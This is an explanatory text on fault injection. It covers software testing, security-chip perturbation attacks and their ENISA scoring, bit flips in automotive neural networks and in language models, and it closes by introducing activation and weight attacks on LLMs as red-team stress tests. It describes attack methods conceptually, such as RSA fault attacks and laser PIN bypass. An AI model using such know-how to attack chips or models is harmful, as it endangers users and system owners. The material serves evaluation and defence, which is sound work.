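Jeffrey Voas, who developed several early methods of software fault injection, argued that fault injection can be useful without imitating real bugs. In one of his methods, a tester overwrites a variable with a value close to the right one and watches whether the error spreads. The results show which parts of a program pass errors on and where a programmer should add checks. The tester doesn't have to know where the remaining bugs are or guess which one might cause the wrong value. Many different bugs can produce the same wrong value, so one injection can represent all of them.

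The experiments on interfaces support Voas's choice of what to inject, since the most common kind of interface error was a value close to the correct one. But they also showed that a bug usually corrupts many values together, which counts against him. A program that withstands one wrong value may not withstand many at once, and a tester who perturbs a single variable won't find out.

Madeira and his colleagues require representative faults because they want to evaluate finished systems, for example by measuring what share of faults a protection mechanism keeps from spreading. If the injected faults differ from those that will occur in service, a customer can learn little from that share about the product she is buying, as the calculation for RTEMS shows.

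One objection to Madeira's side is that it can't fully meet its own standard of representativeness. It takes the kinds of bug from field records of other programs, and its test for realistic locations depends on what developers' tests fail to catch. A list drawn from past bugs may also leave out new kinds of mistake. These are good reasons to treat the percentages with caution, but representativeness still matters just as much to anyone who wants one. Madeira's side also accepts that other work can do without representativeness. Natella points out that programmers who want to improve their tests plant many more kinds of mistake than G-SWFIT does, including some that rarely survive to release. Lanzaro and colleagues write that realism matters less in ordinary testing, where an invalid value is useful if it exposes an input that makes the software fail.

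Philip Koopman questioned whether fault injection makes a good benchmark (a standard test for ranking products). He argued that most general-purpose software is not built to survive internal faults, so injecting one reveals little about how dependable the software is. He had used fault injection himself, working with John DeVale and a tool called Ballista to pass invalid values to 233 operating-system functions and see which ones failed to handle them.

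Benchmark designers can answer this by planting faults in one component and judging another. Natella describes Web-DB, a web server benchmark in which testers plant bugs in the operating system, imitate administrators' mistakes, and measure how well the server keeps working. It is fair to expect a web server to cope with some problems that start outside it.

Web-DB's results raise a different problem for anyone who wants a ranking. On Windows 2003, the benchmark measured how many connections two servers, Apache and Abyss, could serve at an acceptable speed:

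| | Apache | Abyss |
|---|---|---|
| With bugs in the operating system | 13.8 | 10.4 |
| With operator mistakes | 8.8 | 15.4 |
| Average | 11.3 | 12.9 |

Abyss does better on the average, which weights both kinds of fault equally. Apache would do better if bugs made up more than about two-thirds of the faults in service. The right weights depend on how often each kind of fault occurs in real server rooms, which the experiment can't show. Natella suggests that users weight the benchmark's measures, such as speed and availability, according to their needs, but weighting the faults would still require field data.

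### Finding weaknesses and estimating rates

Much of this disagreement goes away once the tester says what she wants to learn. The failure rate of a system in service is

r₁q₁ + r₂q₂ + r₃q₃ + …

where r₁ is how often the first kind of fault occurs and q₁ is the chance that it then causes a failure. Injection measures the q's. To estimate the total, the tester needs every r that matters, a list that leaves out no important kind of fault, and injected faults that cause failures as often as the real ones do. The crash predictions for the A9 failed because the list was incomplete, and the RTEMS campaign would mislead because it injects the wrong mix.

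To find a weakness, she needs only one kind of fault for which q is above zero and some reason to think that r is too. In the Toyota dispute, for example, stopping one software task exposed a design flaw, although it could not show how often that task stopped in cars on the road. Voas mostly wanted to find weaknesses and Madeira mostly wanted to estimate rates, and each is right for his own purpose.

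Schirmeier and Breddemann make a similar distinction. They write that if engineers have designed a mechanism to catch every error of some kind, it hardly matters whether a campaign shows 10% or 15% getting through, because either number means the mechanism is broken.

Injected faults need to be more realistic for comparing two designs than for finding a weakness, but less realistic than for estimating a rate. An error that affects both designs equally doesn't change their ranking. If register injection makes every program look five times as vulnerable as it is, the safest program still ranks first. The ranking goes wrong when the error favours one design, as it would if the testers of the two web servers had left out operator mistakes.

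Realism also matters more when a system passes than when it fails. If a system fails under a crude fault, engineers can investigate that failure and ask whether a real fault could cause it. A pass gives them nothing specific to investigate. If a company tests its product by making a component return error codes, and the product handles them all, the company learns that its error handling works when the component reports a problem. But in the study of ten programs, the most common result of a bug was corrupted data with no error report, and the test doesn't show how the product would handle that.

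## Security chips: rating attacks that corrupt a working circuit

A car safety mechanism that misses 1% of dangerous faults puts people in danger only when one of those faults occurs by chance. A thief with a stolen bank card can choose which faults to cause and keep trying until one works. Even with a 1% chance per attempt, she would probably succeed within a few hundred attempts, unless the card detects the attack and shuts itself down. Makers of secure chips therefore focus more on the resources needed for the easiest successful attack than on the share of faults a chip survives.

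### One faulty signature

The chips in bank cards and passports hold secret keys, which they use to sign messages and prove that the card or passport is genuine. *On the importance of checking cryptographic protocols for faults* (Boneh, DeMillo and Lipton, 1997) showed that a single error in a calculation can reveal such a key.

Their most striking case is RSA, a common method for digital signatures. An RSA key is built from two secret primes, and only their product is public. Many chips do the signing calculation once for each prime and then combine the results, which is about four times as fast as a single large calculation. If an error spoils one of the two calculations, the signature is correct for one prime but not the other. Someone who knows the signed message can then use the faulty signature to work out both primes.

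*On the Importance of Eliminating Errors in Cryptographic Computations* (Boneh, DeMillo and Lipton, 2001), a longer version of the paper, explains that any error works if it affects only one of the two calculations, so the attacker doesn't need to control which bits change. If RSA signatures are computed without the shortcut, the attacker needs about 1,000 faulty ones. Of two protocols that cards can use to identify themselves, one can be attacked with about 10 faulty runs and the other with about 10,000.

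A wrong signature does no harm by itself, unlike the wrong output that moved the throttle in the engine experiment from the first section. A tester who checked only whether shops reject the signature would therefore record a harmless failure. Boneh and colleagues say the simplest remedy is for the chip to check each result before releasing it.

They called their attacks "currently theoretical" and knew of no published experiments. They also expected that the sensors in most smart cards would make causing a useful fault cost more than it was worth. Evaluators now try to measure that cost.

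### How evaluators attack a chip

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products. Under the European Union's scheme based on it, a developer submits a chip to a licensed laboratory, and a certification body reviews the laboratory's work. The rules for rating attacks are in *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) applies the current version of these rules to evaluations that begin on or after 29 December 2025.

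The laboratory analyses the design for weaknesses, then tests them. For a new chip, ENISA expects the testing to take about three person-months. Evaluators must consider a catalogue of known attacks but do not have to carry out every one. ENISA also encourages them to look for new attacks.

In a perturbation attack, the evaluator disturbs the chip while it is working. She may push the voltage, clock or temperature outside the normal range, or aim a laser at part of the circuit. The disturbance can corrupt a value as the processor reads it, make the processor skip an instruction, or reverse the result of a test, such as a PIN check. She usually starts by looking for any disturbance that has a visible effect, then refines its strength, location and timing. Corrupting the chip's final reply is fairly easy but rarely useful, because by then the security-sensitive calculation has finished correctly.

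### What an attack costs in points

When an attack works, the evaluator rates the effort behind it in two phases. Identification covers developing the attack and demonstrating it. Exploitation covers repeating it on another copy of the chip, and ENISA assumes that a different person does this by following a script from the first phase. Each cell below gives the points for identification, then for exploitation:

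| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Under an hour 0/0, under a day 1/3, under a week 2/4, under a month 3/6, over a month 5/8, over four months 6/10 |
| Expertise | Layman 0/0, proficient 2/2, expert 5/4, experts in several fields 7/6 |
| Knowledge of the chip | 0/0 if public, 2/2 if restricted, 4/3 if sensitive, 6/5 if critical, 9/not practical if "critical+" |
| Access to samples | Under 10 chips 0/0, under 30 1/2, under 100 2/4, over 100 3/6 |
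| Equipment | None 0/0, standard 1/2, specialised 3/4, bespoke 5/6, several kinds of bespoke 7/8 |
| Open samples | Public or not needed 0, restricted 2, sensitive 5, critical 9 (identification only) |

**Time** means the time a real attacker would need, which can be longer than the evaluation. Evaluators can extrapolate from partial results, but may award the points for more than four months only if measurements support the estimate. If an attack takes too long to be useful, they call it "not practical", which gives the chip the highest resistance rating against that attack. How long is too long depends on the product. A week is too long if the bank blocks a lost card within days, but a year may be worthwhile if the card contains a key that works across the whole system.

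The **expertise** rating distinguishes attackers who can follow a procedure from those who can invent or adapt one. A proficient attacker can adjust settings as the manual describes, while an expert can implement a newly published attack or get around an unfamiliar defence. Some machines take so much skill to operate that using them counts as expert work.

**Knowledge** is rated by how well the developer protects the information. Customers may receive restricted information under a non-disclosure agreement, while only a few people know information classed as "critical+". The laboratory's own access to confidential documents does not lower the classification.

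**Access** is the number of chips an attacker needs, including any she destroys or fails on. The number considered "not practical" depends on how many chips the developer makes. For a production run of 20,000, it is 1,025 chips for identification and 248 for exploitation.

**Equipment** is rated mainly by purchase price. Machines up to €10,000 are standard, those between €10,000 and €200,000 are specialised, and more expensive ones are bespoke. A workstation for disturbing the power supply is usually standard, and a high-end laser workstation is specialised.

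**Open samples** are versions of the chip that give the evaluator privileges an ordinary customer lacks.

The evaluator adds up the points from both phases:

| Total | The chip resists attackers with |
|---|---|
| 0–15 | No rating |
| 16–20 | Basic attack potential |
| 21–24 | Enhanced-basic |
| 25–30 | Moderate |
| 31 or more | High |

*Cybersecurity requirements for platforms of smartcards and similar devices including secure elements* (2026), a draft European standard, covers chips at two levels of testing. AVA_VAN.4 requires resistance to attackers with moderate attack potential, and AVA_VAN.5 requires resistance to those with high attack potential. A chip can pass AVA_VAN.5 even if the laboratory breaks it, as long as every successful attack requires an attack potential of at least 31 points.

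### A worked rating

Suppose an evaluator uses a laser to make a payment chip accept a wrong PIN. The attack is invented, but the points come from the current table:

| Factor | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Three weeks: 3 | Four days: 4 |
| Expertise | Expert: 5 | Proficient: 2 |
| Knowledge | Restricted: 2 | None beyond the script: 0 |
| Access | 12 chips: 1 | 3 chips: 0 |
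| Equipment | Laser workstation: 3 | Laser workstation: 4 |
| Open samples | Not needed: 0 | – |
| Total | 14 | 10 |

The total of 24 is one point short of moderate resistance. The developer then changes the software to check the PIN twice, with an unpredictable delay between the checks. The evaluator still breaks the chip, but needs six weeks and 40 chips to develop the attack, which raises the identification score to 17. Repeating the attack takes an expert three weeks and 15 chips, which raises the exploitation score to 16. The new total is 33, so this attack no longer prevents the chip from passing at AVA_VAN.5.

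### Finding an attack and repeating it

The smart-card industry added a distinction that the general Common Criteria method lacks, between identifying an attack and exploiting it. It did so because an attack takes much less effort once someone has published a script for it. Finding the right spot and moment for a laser attack may take weeks, but the script specifies both.

Time earns more points in exploitation, probably because an attacker needs it again for every card. Adding the two phases together can hide how easy an attack becomes once its script leaks. If an attack scores 26 points for identification and 5 for exploitation, the chip passes with 31, but anyone who obtains the script faces only the part worth 5. ENISA describes full sharing of the script as a worst case, since rival criminal groups may keep their methods secret. A buyer who wants to know how hard the attack would be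 after a leak should look at the exploitation score separately.

A chip gets a much harsher rating if every card shares the same key. If identification reveals this master key, the attacker has nothing left to repeat, so exploitation generally earns no points. The attack on the improved chip above would then score only 17. Even an attack that needed more than four months, experts in several fields, critical information, more than 100 chips and several kinds of bespoke equipment would score 6 + 7 + 6 + 3 + 7 = 29, still too low for AVA_VAN.5. Developers therefore have a strong reason to give each card its own key.

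### Samples with some defences removed

Searching a finished chip for a weak spot can take a long time and destroy many samples, especially if the chip disables itself when it detects an attack. An open sample lets the evaluator run her own test software without some of the countermeasures, so she can find weak spots quickly and then attack them on the finished chip. On a "sample with known secrets", she already knows the key and can tell whether a partial result is correct. ENISA doesn't allow the developer to alter the circuit for an open sample, partly because the results might not apply to the finished chip.

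The evaluator must then calculate the rating twice. The first calculation estimates the effort an attacker would need with only the real product. The second takes the effort needed with the open sample and adds points for the difficulty of obtaining one. The final rating is normally the lower of the two.

Suppose the improved payment chip scores 33 without open samples. With them, the evaluator needs only three weeks and fewer than ten chips for identification, so that phase drops from 17 points to 13 before she adds the points for the samples:

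| How the developer controls open samples | Score with open samples | Final rating |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive: few samples, strict need | 13 + 5 + 16 = 34 | 33 |
| Restricted: non-disclosure agreement | 13 + 2 + 16 = 31 | 31 |
| Public: no control | 13 + 0 + 16 = 29 | 29 |

The same circuit passes or fails depending on who can get the open samples. Evaluators also have to consider "sibling products", chips on sale with similar features but weaker defences, because an attacker may be able to practise on one instead of an open sample.

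An exception applies when an attack would be impractical without the open sample. If open samples are not public, and the developer formally asserts that users cannot access the relevant function on chips in the field, the evaluator discards the second calculation and rates the attack "not practical". If the developer later changes that statement, the laboratory has to reassess the chip. This rule prevents a chip from failing because of capabilities that only the evaluator had, but it also gives the developer a reason to argue that the attack would be impractical without them. ENISA warns evaluators to estimate the open sample's effect on each factor carefully, because a poor estimate can cause a product to fail unjustly.

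### Fault induction in FIPS 140-3

The United States and Canada run a separate programme for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data and stores keys. Its standard, FIPS 140-3, takes its requirements from the 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 19790, according to *FIPS 140-3 Standards* by NIST, the US standards agency. NIST scheduled validations under the older FIPS 140-2 to move to a historical list on 21 September 2026.

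ISO/IEC's *Security requirements for cryptographic modules* (2012) defines fault induction as changing how hardware behaves by applying transient voltages, radiation, lasers or clock disturbances. It also covers environmental stress, such as temperatures or voltages outside the normal range. Environmental failure protection uses features that keep the module secure under such stress, while environmental failure testing uses methods that give reasonable assurance that the stress will not compromise it.

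The standard has four security levels. According to AMD's *Physical Security* (2024), a guide for chip customers, a module at Level 3 needs either the protective features or the testing. At Level 4, it must have both the features and protection against fault induction.

Laboratories check cryptographic modules against a list of requirements and do not estimate what the cheapest attack would cost. NIST writes that the test methods are meant to be objective and consistent between laboratories. But two modules can both meet Level 4 even if one would cost much more to break. ISO/IEC states that compliance is not sufficient to ensure that a module is secure, and the new edition, *Security requirements for cryptographic modules* (2025), keeps that warning.

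### Ratings get out of date

A chip's rating can fall without any change to the chip. Suppose the laser workstation in the worked example cost €12,000, and a similar one later sells for €9,000. Under the price bands, the workstation would then count as standard equipment and earn two fewer points in each phase. The improved chip would drop from 33 to 29 points and no longer pass at AVA_VAN.5. ENISA acknowledges that tools become cheaper and more widely available, and expects to revise its equipment tables regularly. A rating can also fall because evaluators stop awarding points for the work of inventing a new attack technique after a date set by the certification body.

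The industry association Eurosmart (2022) calls this process "security erosion" and warns that the risk of a successful attack on the chips in identity documents increases over time. Under the European Commission's rules, a change in threats can lead to a reassessment, and the certification body should withdraw the chip's certificate if the chip fails it, but this does not replace passports already issued.

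### Ratings depend on the evaluators

A laboratory can rate only the attacks it thinks of and manages to develop. A chip whose lowest-scoring known attack has 33 points is much weaker than its rating suggests if a more skilled team would have found a 20-point attack. The laboratory's skill can also distort the score of an attack it does find. Evaluators who have broken similar chips already have procedures and software that someone outside the laboratory lacks, so ENISA tells them to rate how difficult the attack would be for an outsider.

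*Making Sense of Smart Card Security Certifications*, an early critique by Reid and Looi, described apparent shortcomings and inconsistencies in the certificates then on offer. A 2012 talk at the smart-card conference CARDIS presented shared attack catalogues and qualification requirements for laboratories as ways to make evaluations more consistent. These measures should set a minimum standard, but they help less with attacks not in the catalogues.

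The developer can challenge the laboratory's figures, and if they cannot agree, the certification body decides. This catches careless estimates, but the developer has an interest in higher scores and no attacker is present to argue for lower ones. For software attacks, GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure chips, lists another problem for its experts to address: how to rate a weakness that nobody can show is exploitable.

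### Conventions for deliberate attacks

An evaluator should describe the attacker's time, skill, knowledge, equipment and number of samples as carefully as an automotive tester describes faults. The result is the effort and resources needed for the easiest attack found, which testing a random sample of faults cannot determine. If no attack succeeds, the evaluator should report how hard she tried, because a short or unskilled search is weak evidence of what a determined attacker could do.

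An evaluator should report the effort needed to find an attack separately from the effort needed to repeat it. If she had privileged access, she must say how it helped and estimate the effort the attack would take without it, considering whether an outsider could get the same access or practise on a similar product. Someone other than the developer should check any claim that outsiders could do neither. The evaluator should also date the rating and plan for retesting, even if the product never changes.

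## Neural networks in cars: corrupting activations to test for hardware faults

Engineers who put neural networks into cars also corrupt activations, but they do it to imitate hardware faults. A particle striking the chip that runs a pedestrian-recognition network can flip a bit in a stored weight or in an activation on its way to the next layer. The engineers want to know how often such a flip makes the network miss a pedestrian, and whether a simple check would detect the flip.

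### Why one bit matters more than the rest

Computers usually store activations as floating-point numbers, a binary version of scientific notation. In the common 32-bit format, one bit gives the sign, eight bits give an exponent E, and 23 bits give a fraction f between 0 and 1. The value is

±(1 + f) × 2^(E − 127)

An activation of 0.5 has f = 0 and E = 126, which is 01111110 in binary. A single flip can turn it into any of these:

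| Flipped bit | New value |
|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 |
| First exponent bit (worth 128) | about 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| Second exponent bit (worth 64) | about 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Last exponent bit (worth 1) | 1 |
| First fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Last fraction bit | 0.50000006 |

The next layer multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up hundreds or thousands of these products. One term near 10³⁸ makes all the others negligible, and the error carries through to later layers. The other flips in the table change the activation by 1 or less, which hardly affects the sum. A classifier picks the class with the highest score, and a small shift in the scores rarely changes which class that is.

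The first exponent bit is 0 for every number smaller than 2, so flipping it makes any ordinary small number enormous. For numbers of 2 or more, the bit is 1 and flipping it shrinks them to almost zero, so the dangerous flips are in the other exponent bits. For example, an activation of 4 has E = 129, or 10000001 in binary, and flipping the bit worth 64 turns it into about 7 × 10¹⁹.

### A safety case built on a range check

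In *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021), Geissler, Qutub and colleagues used this pattern to protect three image classifiers: ResNet-50, VGG-16 and AlexNet. All three are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image to find patterns. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

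They injected two kinds of faults at random locations. A weight fault flipped a bit in a stored weight and lasted for all 1,000 test images, because a car loads the weights once and keeps using them. A neuron fault flipped a bit in a layer's output and lasted for only one image, because the next image overwrites that memory. They counted a failure when the network classified an image correctly without the fault and incorrectly with it.

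Flipping one random bit of the 32 caused a failure in 1.3% to 2.4% of cases. For weight faults, at least 99.5% of the failures came from the first exponent bit. A random flip hits that bit one time in 32, or 3.1%, so more than half of the flips in that bit spoiled the classification. Activations vary more in size than weights do. In AlexNet, only about a quarter of the failures from neuron faults came from the first exponent bit. Flips in the fraction bits caused no failures in any of the networks.

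The safety mechanism was a range check. The team ran 143,000 training images through the networks and recorded the largest activation at each of several points. These maxima ranged from 1 to 45 in ResNet-50 and from 65 to 170 in AlexNet. The team then added layers that compare every activation with the recorded limits. The check raised an alarm in at least 98.9% of the cases in which a flip led to a wrong class, and it raised none on the test images when there was no fault. Some alarms were unnecessary, including nearly a fifth of those for neuron faults in VGG-16, where the network would have given the right answer anyway.

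After an alarm, the network still has to produce an answer. An earlier method, Ranger, replaces the bad value with the limit, and another method sets it to zero. Setting it to zero worked better for weight faults, especially in VGG-16 and AlexNet. This is probably because a filter uses the same weight across the whole image, so one bad weight can corrupt a whole map of activations. Replacing those activations with the limit fills the map with the largest values the layer produced in training, whereas setting them to zero only removes information.

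To compare repairs, the team flipped only sign and exponent bits, which made each flip about four times as likely to cause a failure. With ten flips per image, weight faults caused the unprotected networks to fail on at least 50% of images, and neuron faults on at least 32%. Setting out-of-range values to zero cut these rates to about 1% and under 0.5%, respectively.

These figures leave out runs in which a number overflowed to infinity or became undefined. A program can easily detect such values, so Geissler and colleagues assumed that the car would switch to a backup classifier, repeat the calculation or make an emergency stop. That assumption matters a lot when there are many faults. With ten weight faults, VGG-16 and AlexNet produced such values in 22% and 26% of runs, even with the range check.

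The results enter the safety case through a formula for risk, summed over the types of fault:

risk = Σ P × [(1 − D) + (1 − M)] × S

P is the probability of the fault, D is the chance of detecting it, M is the chance of repairing its effect, and S is the severity of the outcome if it is not detected and repaired. Adding the shortfalls in D and M is a good approximation when both shortfalls are small. The alarm rates support the value of D, and the failure rates after repair support the value of M. As in other injection experiments, P has to come from another source, and the team treated it as a fixed property of the hardware.

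To estimate S, they retrained ResNet-50 on pictures from traffic cameras. They counted an error as critical if it moved an object into a less vulnerable group, for example from pedestrian to car, or from car to background. Without protection, neuron faults most often made the network classify objects as background, which is the worst kind of error because the network misses the object entirely. The range check reduced critical errors by at least as large a fraction as other errors, so the remaining errors were no more severe on average.

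The weakest part of the argument is its use of training images to set the limits. An unusual but real scene could push an activation above any value those images produced, and the check would then delete correct information. Geissler and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of images affects the argument. The check also misses any wrong value within the limits, as the engine controller's check missed a throttle value of 69 degrees. Someone who optimises a small change to many activations can usually stay within the limits, so a 99% detection rate for bit flips does not measure how well the check would detect such an attack.

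### DriveFI: looking for the worst moment

One misclassified image rarely causes a crash, because a car takes many pictures a second and combines them with data from other sensors. In *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) therefore tested two complete driving systems in simulation, NVIDIA's DriveAV and Baidu's Apollo. Their tool, DriveFI, could flip bits in the graphics processor or overwrite values passed between parts of the software, such as the distance to an obstacle or the throttle command.

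They began with random faults. In 2,400 runs of DriveAV with bit flips in the graphics processor, 1.9% of the faults changed a command to the throttle, brakes or steering, and 7.35% made the software crash or hang. None created a hazard, which the team defined as coming within a metre of the obstacle ahead or leaving the lane. About 5,000 other random experiments over several weeks also produced no hazards. New sensor data corrected most errors within a fraction of a second, and in most scenes the car had plenty of room.

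A fault is much more dangerous when the car has little room to stop. Jha and colleagues measured the car's safety margin as the distance it could travel without hitting anything, minus its stopping distance. In one simulated motorway scene, another vehicle moved into the car's lane and the margin shrank from 20 metres to 2. DriveFI then raised the throttle command from 0.2 to 0.6, and the margin fell below zero, so the car could no longer brake in time.

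To find such moments, the team trained a Bayesian network on data from fault-free runs and runs with random faults. The network is a statistical model of how the variables in the driving system influence one another. At each moment in a recording of a fault-free drive, the tool set one variable to a faulty value, predicted the car's speed and direction one step later, and calculated the new safety margin. It kept the faults that reduced a positive margin to zero or less.

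Each Apollo scenario had 2,400 scenes and 41 types of fault, or 98,400 combinations. Simulating all of them at nine minutes each would have taken 615 days. For three scenarios, the Bayesian method selected 561 faults in less than four hours, and simulating those took another 54 hours. Of the 561 faults, 460 created a hazard, and 95% of these hazards were accidents involving a pedestrian. All 460 occurred in 68 of the 7,200 scenes. In typical scenes, the system first registered a pedestrian or the car began to brake.

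DriveFI produced 460 hazards and random injection produced none partly because they injected different kinds of fault. The three scenarios had about 295,000 possible faults, of which at least one in 640 was hazardous. If all 5,000 random injections had come from that list, about eight should have created a hazard. But many were bit flips in the graphics processor, which are much milder than setting the throttle to its maximum or deleting an obstacle. A bit flip could corrupt any of the variables on the list, but the experiments don't show how often it would produce those values. DriveFI was therefore a good way to find weaknesses, but its 82% success rate is not an estimate of how often a hardware fault would cause an accident.

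### Flipped bits in language models

Those two studies dealt with vision and driving. More recent work covers language models, which write their answers one token at a time, so an early error can affect every token after it.

Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, flipped one bit per run in an activation or a weight of three models with roughly 4 to 9 billion parameters. They tested the models on 13 tasks, including multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. Averaged over the models, accuracy fell by at most about five percentage points on any task. Timing mattered a great deal for multiple-choice questions, where the first token is the answer. On a set of yes-or-no questions, flipping a bit in an activation just before the first token lowered the accuracy of Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini from 84.0% to 79.4%, while flipping one after that token made no difference.

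Flipping the first exponent bit again did the most damage. On the same questions, it lowered Phi's accuracy to 62.8%, while flipping any other bit left accuracy above 80%. These models used float16, a 16-bit format with five exponent bits, in which the flip multiplies a small number by 65,536. Another 16-bit format, bfloat16, has eight exponent bits, like the 32-bit format, so the same flip multiplies a small number by 2¹²⁸. Huang and colleagues found bfloat16 the most fragile of the formats they tried, and whole-number formats the most robust.

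Flips in the last three or four layers did more harm than flips in the early and middle layers, probably because fewer layers remained to dampen the error. The team also tried a safety mechanism in which the model generates the first token twice and starts again if the two differ. It caught 82% of the harmful faults and delayed the first token by only 3.4%. Most of the faults it missed had corrupted the model's stored record of the prompt, which both attempts used.

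Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, flipped many weight bits at once, at rates from one bit in a trillion (10⁻¹²) to one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). They give typical rates of about 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹¹ for protected memory in data centres and 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁸ for memory on the chip. At low rates, most of the bad answers to mathematics problems were fluent but contained faulty reasoning. As the rate rose, models began to mix languages or stop early, and finally produced meaningless strings of tokens. The change was abrupt in programming tasks, where all the corrupted answers were meaningless above a rate of 10⁻⁹.

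A rough calculation helps to explain this. A model with 7 billion weights of 16 bits each has 112 billion bits. At a rate of 10⁻⁹, about 112 of them flip, and around seven of those are first exponent bits. At 10⁻¹², only about one run in nine has any flip at all. Some of the fluent but wrong answers at the lowest rates are therefore probably mistakes that the model would have made anyway. A tester can separate the two only by comparing each answer with the model's fault-free answer to the same question. (Attackers can also flip stored weight bits deliberately, and by choosing the right ones they can do far more damage than the same number of random flips.)

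Flipping a bit in an activation simplifies what happens in hardware. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, injected faults into individual instructions as a graphics processor ran small language models. Such a fault can crash the program as well as change its output. Testers who only alter activations see wrong data but miss effects specific to the processor, much as the simulations of the Cortex-A9 missed most of its crashes. Simulating the processor's circuits would be even more accurate, but it is extremely slow, and chip makers do not publish the designs of their latest processors.

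Hardware faults can also damage a model during training. According to *TrainSDC* (2026), the team behind Google's Gemini estimated that silent errors, which trigger no alarm, could affect training at their scale every one to two weeks. A small error that biases every later update can do more harm than a large one that fades as training continues. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) focuses on permanent defects in the chips, which can repeatedly disturb training without stopping it.

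*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) compared the results of real machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests with those of healthy machines. The errors did not occur evenly over time, and their pattern differed from machine to machine. Few researchers can get such machines, so *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) simulates intermittent faults. Given the results from the real machines, simulated faults spread evenly over time and across machines would not be representative.

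### Broken, or just not good enough

Suppose a car's camera network fails to recognise a pedestrian. If a flipped bit caused the error, the system malfunctioned, and ISO 26262 applies. If the hardware and program worked exactly as built, but the training images included too few people in dark clothes at night, then the network was not good enough for the road. That problem falls under ISO 21448, which covers the "safety of the intended functionality".

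Jha and colleagues describe a fatal crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot was following another car. When that car changed lanes, the Tesla accelerated and recognised the next vehicle too late. Investigators attributed the crash to the design of the perception system, but a hardware fault that delayed recognition could have had the same result. By injecting a delay, engineers can test how the rest of the car copes with late recognition, whether a design flaw or a hardware fault causes it.

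Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, set the cause aside altogether. They corrupted the information that the perception system passes to the part of the software that controls the car. They called these errors hallucinations, meaning false perceptions that the control software treats as real. In their simulation, a car had to cross a junction without traffic lights while five other vehicles had right of way. They compared 9,661 runs with injection switched on to 8,695 runs without it:

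| Injected error | Odds of a collision, compared with no injection |
|---|---|
| Missed vehicle | 5.2 times |
| Blind region | 4.9 times |
| Vehicles seen at the wrong angle | 2.5 times |
| Phantom vehicle | 2.2 times |
| Delay of 0.3 or 0.6 seconds | 1.8 times |
| Vehicles seen at the wrong distance | 1.5 times (not statistically significant) |

Overall, injection raised the odds of a collision to 3.09 times the baseline and cut the average minimum distance to another vehicle from 8.6 to 7.0 metres. The increase in odds probably understates the danger of an actual hallucination, because many runs counted as injected contained no error. In half of the test conditions, the program decided once, at the start of each run, whether to inject an error, with a probability between 1% and 50%. That probability averaged about 18%, so roughly four in five of those runs had no error.

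Nascimento and colleagues used a deliberately simple controller and a single type of junction, so the ranking could change in other traffic. Their method is useful for finding out which perception errors the rest of the car can tolerate, but it can't explain why a network would miss a vehicle, because they never changed the network's activations.

The line between a malfunction and an insufficiency is harder to draw for a trained network than for ordinary software. A programmer's bug makes a program depart from its specification, but a trained network often has no detailed specification because the training data take its place. An engineer could call mislabelled pictures of pedestrians a systematic fault in development, but if there were too few such pictures, she would more naturally call the network insufficient. Either way, the problem is like the wrapped speed register from the first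 section, and the rate of hardware faults can't be used to estimate how likely it is to appear. This is also true of most of the problems evaluators look for when they perturb a language model's activations.

### Standards for AI in safety-related systems

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), also known as ISO/PAS 8800, applies to safety-related AI in mass-produced vehicles. According to its statement of scope, it covers both AI outputs that are not good enough and errors that are systematic or come from random hardware faults. UL Solutions' *Safety-Related Systems in Road Vehicles with Artificial Intelligence* describes it as an extension of ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, neither of which deals with the particular ways AI models go wrong.

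The August 2024 draft from ISO has sections on fault models and methods for testing AI components, and an annex on adapting the system and software volumes of ISO 26262 to machine learning. The published version concentrates on machine learning in general and, according to ISO, does not focus on the details of specific methods such as deep neural networks. A developer who wants to corrupt activations will therefore need other sources to decide which layers to target and how large the changes should be. The trade publication All About Industries lists simulation, replays of recorded scenarios and robustness tests as the main testing tools under the new document. Testers can use all of these without access to a network's activations.

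ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers AI in safety-related systems, not only in cars. As a technical report, it offers guidance but sets no requirements. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the text unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). It explicitly encourages the use of established fault injection methods, stating that they "have direct extension to AI systems". In a simulation, testers can inject faults into the whole system, a component or part of a component, and can combine faults in ways that no road test could. They should assess how faithful the simulation is and support their claims with evidence, for instance by comparing its results with physical tests.

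The report lists adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to mislead a network, among the ways to look for data that make a network unstable. It covers vulnerability to random hardware failures in a separate section. An optimised change to the activations of a network on healthy hardware is not quite the same as either.

TR 5469 also describes a difficulty that affects any such test. In conventional software, engineers usually design safety measures so that they can check each one separately. In a trained network they often can't, because training data added to reduce one risk may also change how the network handles another. Geissler and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping their range check outside the trained weights, so they could inject a fault, see whether the check raised an alarm, and compare repairs without retraining the network.

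## Language models: activation and weight attacks as stress tests

People who test language models for dangerous behaviour worry about untried prompts and rarely about flipped bits, because their models run on healthy hardware. An untried prompt might make a model give out instructions for a weapon, for example. Testers can't try every prompt. Llama 3, a family of models from Meta, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so there are roughly 10¹⁰² possible prompts of just 20 tokens. Some evaluators therefore alter a model's activations or weights and treat the result as a stand-in for the prompts they can't test.

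### Why a changed activation might stand in for an unknown prompt

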